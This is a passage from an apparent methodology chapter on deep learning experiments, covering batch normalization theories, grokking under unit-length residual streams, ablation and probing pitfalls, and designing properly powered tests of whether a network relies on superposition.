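*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison in simplified networks, with ten random starts for each. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) as the others, but at a tenth of their learning rate because larger rates didn't work. Some of its higher loss may therefore be due to too little training.

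### What people thought batch normalization did

Researchers can all agree that a part helps training and still be wrong about why. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's input using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, then applies a trained scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to reduce "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs when the weights of earlier layers change. They thought that steadier inputs would speed up training. Networks with batch normalization did train much faster, and this explanation became the accepted one.

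Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They added random noise just after each batch normalization and changed the noise distribution at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training.

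They also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They proved a version of this and found that gradients were much more predictable with batch normalization. Three other normalizations smoothed the loss similarly and helped training about as much. But none of these experiments removed the smoothness while keeping the rest of batch normalization, which is the kind of test the older explanation failed.

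Other explanations have followed. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the benefit comes at least partly from separating the length of a weight vector from its direction. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that batch normalization moves the boundaries between a network's linear regions toward the training data, even before the first update. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalization both limits capacity and smooths the loss. One 2026 textbook, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, says that smoothing is the more testable explanation and is compatible with the original one, while another, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, still gives only the original. The improvement in performance is consistent with all of these explanations, so it isn't evidence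 for one over another.

### A residual stream of fixed length

Networks trained on modular addition often get every training sum right long before they get unseen sums right, a delay known as grokking. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, suspected that the length of the residual-stream vectors contributes to the delay, because a network can use that length to memorize training examples. LayerNorm doesn't prevent this, since it rescales only the copy of the vector that a module reads.

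Yildirim therefore divided the stream itself by its length, before each module and after each addition, so that only its direction could carry information. These networks trained stably only after Yildirim also changed the output, making the score for each answer 10 times the cosine of the angle between the final vector and that answer's weight vector.

One-layer transformers with each design learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The table gives the average number of epochs, over ten seeds, before they generalized. Each epoch was a single update on all the training pairs.

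| Design | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Unit length, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Unit length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

Without weight decay, the unit-length network was 22 times as fast as the LayerNorm network at the lower learning rate and 9.5 times as fast at the higher one. But raising the learning rate alone made the LayerNorm network about seven times as fast. Because only two rates were tested, the size of the advantage with each network at its best rate is unknown.

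All these networks eventually reached 100% accuracy, so the experiment compares how soon training finds a solution. To see whether the solutions were alike, Yildirim restricted each network's output to its five strongest frequencies. Accuracy stayed at 99.98% with LayerNorm and 99.96% with unit length. Both designs therefore rely on a few periodic components, though this check can't distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

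In a separate experiment, Yildirim fixed attention so that each of the three input tokens (a, b and the equals sign) got a weight of 1/3. All ten LayerNorm networks reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 epochs, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Ordinary attention gives the same equal weights when its queries are zero, so fixing the weights adds no capacity. As with the deep plain network, the more flexible design can represent a good solution, but training takes longer to find it. The result is hard to reconcile with Yildirim's description of the Pizza as a memorizing solution, because Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in networks with constant attention.

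Yildirim also changed one of the optimizer's settings for the uniform-attention runs. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, kept that setting fixed and still found a large effect. All ten of their baseline networks generalized with uniform attention, after 4,880 epochs on average, but only two of ten did so within 50,000 epochs with learned attention.

### Which of the changes does the work

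Yildirim's unit-length design without weight decay differs from the LayerNorm baseline in several ways. Hampton and colleagues tested every combination of four of them: fixing the length of the stream, fixing the length of the output weights, multiplying the scores by 10, and removing weight decay. Their baseline had no normalization. The table shows the number of epochs needed to reach 95% accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over the runs that reached it within 50,000 epochs. All ten runs did unless otherwise noted in the table.

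| Output weights and scale | Free length, weight decay | Unit length, weight decay | Unit length, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ×1 | 44,100 (2 of 10) | 4,500 | none of 10 |
| Ordinary, ×10 | 21,900 | 2,760 | none of 10 |
| Fixed length, ×1 | 24,680 | 660 | 911 (9 of 10) |
| Fixed length, ×10 | 9,420 | 820 | 1,240 |

Without weight decay, no run generalized when the stream's length was free, and fixing that length worked only if the output weights also had fixed length. With weight decay, free-length networks did generalize, but fixing the stream's length sped up learning by a factor of 8 to 37. Hampton and colleagues point out that fixing the stream's length also limits the size of the scores, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of geometry from that of output scale.

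Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) give more direct evidence that length matters in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*. They trained a network without LayerNorm and checked at each step how much its training loss would rise if the input to its feed-forward module had length 1. The increase was large while the network was memorizing and shrank as it generalized, which suggests that the memorized solution used length. They also found that LayerNorm's position strongly affected how fast networks generalized, although the networks all ended up with periodic embeddings wherever it was placed.

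Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, left the architecture alone and added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖h‖ − √d)² / d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of an activation vector, d is its number of entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feed-forward network trained to add modulo 97 generalized after 2,460 epochs with the penalty, compared with 15,540 under strong weight decay. A transformer improved less, from 8,000 epochs to 5,200. The penalty doesn't change which functions the network can compute, so the speed-up can't come from a change in capacity.

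Tiwari and colleagues link the gain partly to a flatter loss. Their measure of curvature was 42.5 under weak weight decay, 3.2 under strong weight decay and 1.4 with the penalty. Strong weight decay was still six times slower than the penalty, so flatness alone probably explains little of the difference.

### What the permutation test rules out

Yildirim's explanation is that numbers in modular addition naturally lie on circles, and a stream of fixed length suits circles. As a negative control, the same designs learned to combine permutations of five items. There are 120 such permutations, and the order in which they are combined matters. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the reverse order gives CAB. Earlier studies found that networks solve this task with more complicated structures than circles.

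Eight of ten LayerNorm networks generalized, after 39,900 epochs on average, and so did eight of ten RMSNorm networks. None of the ten unit-length networks generalized within 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay. They reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but stayed near chance on the others. Yildirim concludes that unit length biases networks toward particular kinds of solution and does not help optimization in general.

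The control rules out a generic speed-up, at least under these training conditions, but optimization could still explain the result, because the same constraint could make good solutions easier to find on one task and harder to find on another. A bias toward circles would also work by affecting which solutions training finds.

The failure may also depend on the training settings. At the learning rates used for addition, no design generalized on permutations within 100,000 epochs. After Yildirim raised the rate to 0.001, most of the baselines generalized. The unit-length networks might likewise need a different learning rate or output scale. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives two sets of training settings for the same one-layer transformer on this task, one that delays generalization and one that avoids the delay.

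Hampton and colleagues also report results that make the explanation based on circles less convincing. They tested the unit-length design on other tasks, using embeddings that already contained periodic features. All ten runs learned multiplication modulo 113 and addition modulo 97, but only one of ten learned subtraction modulo 113. Subtraction has the same circular structure as addition, so the constraint should have suited it. However, they trained no baseline on subtraction, so they can't rule out that the task was harder under these conditions.

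The order of the inputs might matter more than circles. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the answer in addition and multiplication, but it usually does in subtraction and permutations. With 30% of the ordered pairs in the training set, the chance that it includes a given pair or its mirror image is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A network that ignores order can therefore learn much more from the same data. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) adds some support, since training networks to represent (a, b) and (b, a) alike, without giving them the answers, made them generalize 2.7 times as fast in the median run. Addition modulo 59 seems to be an exception, since all ten of Hampton and colleagues' runs failed, but those runs had only about 1,040 training pairs, compared with 3,830 for modulo 113.

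### Improvements that don't carry over

If the effect of a design change depends heavily on training conditions, the effect may disappear when someone else tries the change. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published transformer variants in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either were small changes, such as a different activation function, used more parameters or computation, or had been developed in that same codebase. Incorrect implementation is unlikely to explain why the others failed, because the researchers asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied approved it.

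Fedus and colleagues kept the training settings almost entirely fixed, which could have put unusual designs at a disadvantage. To test this, they tuned one such design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Before tuning, its loss after a short run was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. Only two of the 25 configurations they tested improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265. This closed about 60% of the gap, but mainly by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model, so the best version had lost much of what made the design different.

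Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in models of 1.2 billion parameters (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They trained the baseline with three seeds to estimate how much results vary by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, two modifications were better than the baseline on an average of 12 benchmarks, five were worse, and the other 12 were indistinguishable from it. HybridNorm, one of the two better modifications, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with each of three seeds, always between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A design that beats the baseline at one size can therefore fail to train when only the model's size changes.

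Zhao and colleagues did not tune each modification separately, because they regard such tuning as a confound. That makes sense for finding improvements that work without adjustment, but it is the wrong choice for testing what a design can represent, because a poor score may mean only that the shared settings suit the baseline better. Their results also show that a failure can barely change the loss. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

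### Telling capacity from trainability

Several tests can help to separate the two explanations when a changed network performs badly.

| Test | Meaning if the changed network does well | Meaning if it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Measure performance on the training data | It can fit the data, so the problem is which solution it finds | It lacks capacity or trains poorly |
| Tune each design separately | The shared settings caused the gap | Lack of capacity becomes more likely |
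| Train for longer | It learns slowly | Little, if it is still improving |
| Set the weights by hand | It has enough capacity | Little, without a proof that no weights work |
| Start from the original's weights and keep training | It has enough capacity, so failure from a random start is a training problem | It lacks capacity, or the old weights are a bad starting point |
| Distillation: train it to copy the original's outputs | It has enough capacity | It lacks capacity or still trains poorly |

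Error on the training data can distinguish cases that look the same on test data. He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer residual network on the small images of CIFAR-10. Its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer one, but both fitted the training data almost perfectly. The researchers attributed the difference to overfitting. The 34-layer plain network, by contrast, failed to fit even its training data.

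Training loss can be misleading when the designs limit their outputs differently. In Hampton and colleagues' networks whose stream and output weights have fixed length and whose scale is 1, each score is a cosine. At best, the right answer can score 1 while each of the other 112 scores −1/112. The right answer then has a probability of only 0.024, and the loss is 3.73, not far below the 4.73 from guessing. Yet all ten such networks with weight decay passed 95% accuracy on unseen sums, so training accuracy would be a fairer comparison here.

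Tuning is informative only if both designs get a similar amount of it, and good settings can be easy to miss. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, the fastest method made generalization 17 times as fast by training networks to treat swapped inputs alike and holding the overall size of their weights fixed. Ordinary training matched that speed when the weights had exactly the right size, but did far worse at other sizes. A coarse search could easily have missed that size and made ordinary training look inherently slow.

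Any time limit on training is somewhat arbitrary. One of Yildirim's RMSNorm networks, trained on permutations, generalized only after 91,600 of the 100,000 epochs allowed. Networks can also lose accuracy with more training. In one of Hampton and colleagues' experiments, all 50 two-layer networks passed 95% accuracy at some point, but after 50,000 epochs only 23 of 25 baselines and 20 of 25 unit-length networks were still above it. A single final score would not show how early the unit-length networks generalized or how often they later got worse.

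Setting a network's weights by hand gives the firmest evidence that it can compute the answer, as in the copying argument for deep plain networks, but people can do this only for tasks they understand well. For permutations, it would be easier to train the unit-length network on all 14,400 pairs. If it learned them all, the design could evidently compute the complete table, and its failure when trained on 30% of the pairs would mean that training did not find the general solution.

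A version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm can perform almost as well as the original when it starts from trained weights. If the same design failed from a random start, training would be the cause. Researchers can also transfer only part of a solution. Tiwari and colleagues describe GrokTransfer, which speeds up generalization by copying embeddings from another trained model. Hampton and colleagues put periodic features into their baseline's embeddings by hand. With weight decay, the number of runs that generalized rose from two in ten to eight in ten, but those runs still took 28,550 epochs on average. The periodic features alone were evidently not enough for fast learning.

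What successful distillation would show depends on the inputs used. If the unit-length network learned to copy a trained LayerNorm network on all the permutation pairs, that would show it has the capacity to compute the answers, since the copied outputs would include those for the unseen pairs. Copying only on the training pairs would test whether the original's full set of probabilities can help the new network learn a general solution when the correct answers alone do not. In either case, the new network could match the original's outputs and still represent permutations differently, just as the two skull networks produced the same picture from different internal representations.

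## What a sound experiment would need

An experiment that tests whether a network uses some representation R must be designed to rule out other explanations of the result. Each requirement below rules out one.

| Requirement | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| State in advance a prediction that rival explanations don't share | Any harmful change would have given this result |
| Change one property and match the rest, including capacity | Side effects lowered the score |
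| Measure R in both networks | The change didn't block R, or the original never had it |
| Apply the constraint at several strengths | The network broke at one extreme setting |
| Include a negative control | The change affects training in general |
| Restore R without undoing the side effects | The restoring change repaired something else |
| Intervene on R in the original network | The original had R but didn't use it |

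The LayerNorm added to SoLU fell short as a restoring change, because it allowed superposition again but also corrected the scale of the activations.

Predictions of no effect are especially useful, because a change that damages a network generally would rarely leave performance intact in exactly the cases a theory predicts. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of DNA, and whose layers combine only nearby positions. Tian argued that normalization computed over the whole sequence still gives these networks information from distant positions if the labels come in long runs. Before testing, Tian named two cases in which this theory predicts no effect, and found no effect in either.

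A probe alone is not enough to measure R. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position. The textbook method divides N by B^D, and a linear probe could recover that quotient almost perfectly from the activations at the token for D. They then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with values from another input. The answer changed only when the two inputs differed in D. If the output had depended on a quotient from that token, a different N or B should have changed the answer too. The quotient was also substantially decodable in untrained networks, so an experiment needs to compare the probe's score with an untrained baseline and test whether the network uses what the probe decodes.

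### What an intervention can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by a hierarchy from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

- Association: do certain activations go with refusing a request?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular request, which the model answered, would different activations have made it refuse?

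Evidence from one level doesn't establish claims at the next. If intervening on a set of activations changes the refusal rate, those activations can affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be the only route to refusal, and the model may not need them. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That judgment depends heavily on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes".

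An architecture ablation is an intervention on the design, and with enough runs it can show that one design performs worse on average than another. But "this network would have failed without R" is a counterfactual about one set of weights. To evaluate it, a researcher has to infer the conditions that produced the actual result, make the change, and work out the result under those same conditions. Experiments on people can't do this because, as Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can rerun patients who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

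McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that researchers know a neural network's causal structure completely, down to the individual weights. They can easily find out what would have happened on a given input if one activation had been zero, because they can rerun the network with that change. It is harder to define "without R", because researchers must decide which activations change, what replaces them, and whether later layers may respond. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such interventions give the right counterfactual answer in transformers.

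"Without R" could also mean that the network never developed R. Testing this requires retraining, which produces a different network, so the experiment can only support a claim about what networks with such designs tend to learn.

### Deleting a direction can leave the information behind

Ablating components of the original network is a necessary check, but it can mislead. Researchers often train a linear probe to find R, delete the probe's direction from the activations, and see whether performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the deletion in 60 networks, one for each combination of three tasks, five designs and four seeds. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

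Deleting the direction a probe uses can leave the information in the network. Suppose two neurons hold the same value y, so the activations are (y, y), and the probe uses the first neuron. Deleting that neuron's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. Performance collapses if later layers rely on the first neuron, but not if they rely on the second. Since y is still present in either case, neither result shows whether the network needs it.

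A better test repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance, then runs the network without any of those directions. Jiang compared this with deleting equally many random directions. The tasks included tracking whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and combining permutations of three items. Deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance on these tasks. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. Deleting only one direction would therefore have wrongly suggested that the networks didn't use the information.

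The improved test has limits. In one network, 23 deletions brought the probe down to chance, but the network still did the task perfectly well. It may have held the information in a nonlinear form, which this method doesn't remove. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance within the allowed number of deletions.

### When other parts make up for the damage

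McGrath and colleagues removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the leading answer's score with how much the score fell when they removed the layer. The score often fell by much less than the layer had contributed, because later attention layers sometimes contributed more, which the researchers call the Hydra effect, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. When they removed a middle layer, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

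This model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been a natural explanation. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small effect doesn't mean a part is unimportant.

A single deletion also can't show what kind of compensation took place. Consider two simple networks:

- In one, an early layer adds 1 to the answer's score, and a later layer subtracts 0.7 times whatever the early layer added. The score is 0.3. Deleting the early layer makes it 0.
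- In the other, the early layer adds 1, and a backup adds 0.7 only if the early layer's output is missing entirely. The score is 1. Deleting the early layer makes it 0.7.

Reducing a layer's output by different amounts can distinguish two mechanisms that full deletion can't. Deleting the early layer lowers the score by 0.3 both in the network with constant opposition and in the one with a backup, but halving its output lowers the score by 0.15 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

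Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps from normal to neutral to reversed, and measured the contributions of later components. In 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Most of the later components' apparent repair was therefore opposition that was already present before the signal was changed.

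Ahmad and colleagues probably go too far in presenting this as a single explanation for self-repair, because they studied mainly one narrow task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that repair in ordinary text varied greatly from token to token. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final LayerNorm, which amplifies whatever remains after a deletion, as it did in Drori's circuits. Ahmad and colleagues found that this amplification explained at most 4.5% of the effect they examined.

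What replaces the deleted part matters as well. Rushing and Nanda show that setting a head's output to zero can raise the right token's score even when the head had been helping, again because of LayerNorm. A replacement taken from another text may instead conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) therefore proposes measuring importance with the least harmful replacement that contains no information about the current input.

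### Knockout and knockdown

Tian tested the blocks that let a sequence labeler combine information from positions farther apart, both by removing them after training and by training without them. As with DETR's encoder, the two methods gave very different results. Removing the blocks after training reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training without them on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as much on real genomes.

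Most of the difference came from normalization. The blocks contained normalization layers that supplied information from the whole sequence, and removing the blocks removed those layers. A network trained without the blocks got the same information from its remaining normalization layers. When Tian computed normalization separately at each position, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The remaining gap was about what one would expect from adaptation during training.

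Geneticists face a similar disagreement. A knockout disables a gene by changing its DNA, while a knockdown leaves the gene intact but reduces the amount of protein made from it. Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, did both to a zebrafish gene for actin, a protein that muscles need. Fish with the mutated gene swam 23% less than their normal siblings. Fish with the normal gene that were injected with the more effective of two blocking molecules swam about 77% less than controls. A related actin gene was about 40 times as active as usual in the mutants, but its activity did not increase in the knockdown fish.

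Two controls make this explanation convincing, and both have counterparts in neural networks.

Sztal and colleagues injected the blocking molecule into the mutants, which no longer had a working gene to block. None of the 46 mutants developed severe muscle defects, but 39 of 41 normal siblings did, so side effects of the injection did not cause the defects. Similarly, an intervention meant to disable R should do little in a network that never had R.

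Reducing the related gene's activity produced severe defects in 11 of 29 mutants but in none of the 28 siblings with two normal copies of the original gene. If a redesigned network performs well because it has a substitute for R, disabling the suspected substitute should likewise harm its performance much more than the original network's.

The parallel is loose. Both interventions affected the fish from early in development, so the knockdown fish also had time to adapt. The review *Genetic compensation* infers that when only the mutants compensate, the trigger comes before the loss of the protein's function, and may be the damaged gene itself or the RNA copied from it. Training a network instead adjusts the weights in response to errors, and so to the lost function. The genes HDAC-1 and HDAC-2 are a closer match, because knocking out or knocking down either one makes the other more active,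 which suggests a feedback loop.

### A worked design: does a small language model rely on superposition?

The following hypothetical experiment meets all seven requirements, at least approximately. It uses a transformer with 10 million parameters, trained on children's stories, with 1,024 neurons in each feed-forward layer. As with SoLU, the neurons compete, but the competition has an adjustable strength β:

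f(x)ᵢ = c · xᵢ · sigmoid(1.7xᵢ)^(1−β) · softmax(x)ᵢ^β

At β = 0 this is nearly GELU, and at β = 1 it is SoLU times a constant. For each layer and strength, the experimenter sets c before training so that the outputs have GELU's typical size, then keeps c fixed. This removes SoLU's most obvious side effect.

A drop in performance could come either from competition making the network train badly or from crowding, SoLU's tendency to weaken neurons that are active together.

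The arms are:

- the ordinary network, with β = 0
- competition at strengths of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1
- competition at full strength, but only within groups of 16 neurons, so that a feature can spread across groups without being suppressed
- the ordinary and full-strength networks again, trained on two artificial texts with known features, one generated from 200 features and the other from 20,000, with eight active at a time in both

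The grouped arm is the restoring change, because it allows superposition again while keeping the softmax and the matched scale. It also relieves crowding, so it can't distinguish between superposition and crowding as explanations. The two artificial texts can distinguish between them, because both have the same number of features active at once, and crowding depends on that number. The text with 200 features is the negative control, since 1,024 neurons have room for all of them without superposition.

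The experimenter sets the learning rate separately for each arm and records the loss on both training text and new text. To measure the representation, the experimenter lists 3,000 properties that a program can label in the stories, such as a particular name or being inside quotation marks. A property counts as a used feature if pushing a layer's activations along the property's direction raises the predictions it should raise, pushing the other way lowers them, and pushes of the same size in random directions do neither. A layer of 1,024 neurons has at most 1,024 independent directions, so if more than 1,024 features pass this test, and none is merely a combination of others, the layer is using superposition.

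Finally, the experimenter gradually raises β from 0 to ¼ in the trained ordinary network, without training it further. This is a graded component ablation with the same constraint.

| Measurement | If superposition matters | If training is the problem | If crowding is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as β rises | Rises steadily | Rises, but tuning closes much of the gap | Rises steadily |
| Used features in an ordinary layer | More than 1,024 | No prediction | At most 1,024 |
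| Competition only within groups | Loss recovers and more features overlap | Little recovery | Loss recovers without more overlap |
| Cost of competition on artificial text | Larger with 20,000 features than with 200 | About the same | About the same |
| Raising β in the finished network | Most harm where overlapping features are active | No prediction | Most harm where many neurons are active |

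All three explanations predict a higher loss as β rises, but three of the measurements together are enough for a provisional decision:

| Does loss rise with β? | More than 1,024 used features? | Larger cost with 20,000 features? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The ordinary network relies on superposition, and losing it explains at least part of the drop |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network uses superposition, but the drop probably has another cause |
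| Yes | No | Yes | Undecided: the list of properties may have missed many features |
| Yes | No | No | Poor training or crowding is more likely, and the grouped arm helps to tell which |
| No | Yes | Either | Count features in the constrained network: the constraint failed to block superposition, or training found a substitute |
| No | No | Either | No sign that the network relies on superposition |

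The design still has weaknesses. A text with 20,000 features is harder to learn, so poor training might hurt performance more on that text. The experimenter would therefore have to tune the learning rate separately for each text. The count of used features also depends on which properties someone thought to list.

### How many runs it takes

Networks trained from different seeds differ in loss even when their design is the same. Let σ be the standard deviation of that spread and δ the true difference between two designs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, in a test that reports a nonexistent difference 5% of the time, the number of runs per arm is about

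2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the difference equals the spread, the formula gives 15.7, or about 16 runs per arm. Detecting a difference half that size takes 63 runs per arm. With three runs per arm, which is common, a test with the same level and power can detect only differences of about three times the spread or more. Evaluating each network on more text barely helps, because the variation is between networks.

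Comparing the artificial texts takes more runs because it means testing whether how much competition hurts performance differs between them, which involves the noise of four averages instead of two. Detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many runs per arm, or 32. The six arms on stories need 96 runs and the four on artificial text need 128, for a total of 224 before any tuning.

### What cheaper designs give up

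Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens takes about 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern chip can do in minutes. Some of the experiments on attention sinks used models with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so each run took 350,000 times as many operations. Few researchers have enough compute for 224 runs of that size to answer one question.

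The simplest way to shrink the experiment is to use fewer seeds. This is reasonable when the expected effect is huge, as when gates nearly eliminated attention sinks, but not when two losses differ by 1%. Another option is to run the full design only on small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. For instance, SoLU's benefit to readability was much smaller in the largest model tested.

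Removal by fine-tuning avoids training from scratch, but it can't show what the design would have learned by itself.

Capacity is easier to match when an experiment changes the training signal instead of the architecture, though this doesn't save computation. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters trained with part of the loss masked, so that copying earlier sequences doesn't help to predict the next token. This discourages induction heads throughout training, but the changed signal may affect more than copying.

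For the largest models, component ablation may be the only practical option. Researchers can apply it at several strengths, compare it with ablating random directions and refit their probes. They can also use the weights to look for components likely to compensate for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a key neuron writes matches the direction a later component reads. Across 81 components, the match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the component's response, although it didn't predict whether the component would oppose or reinforce the signal. Such tests can show what a finished model uses, but not whether a model trained without it would have done just as well.
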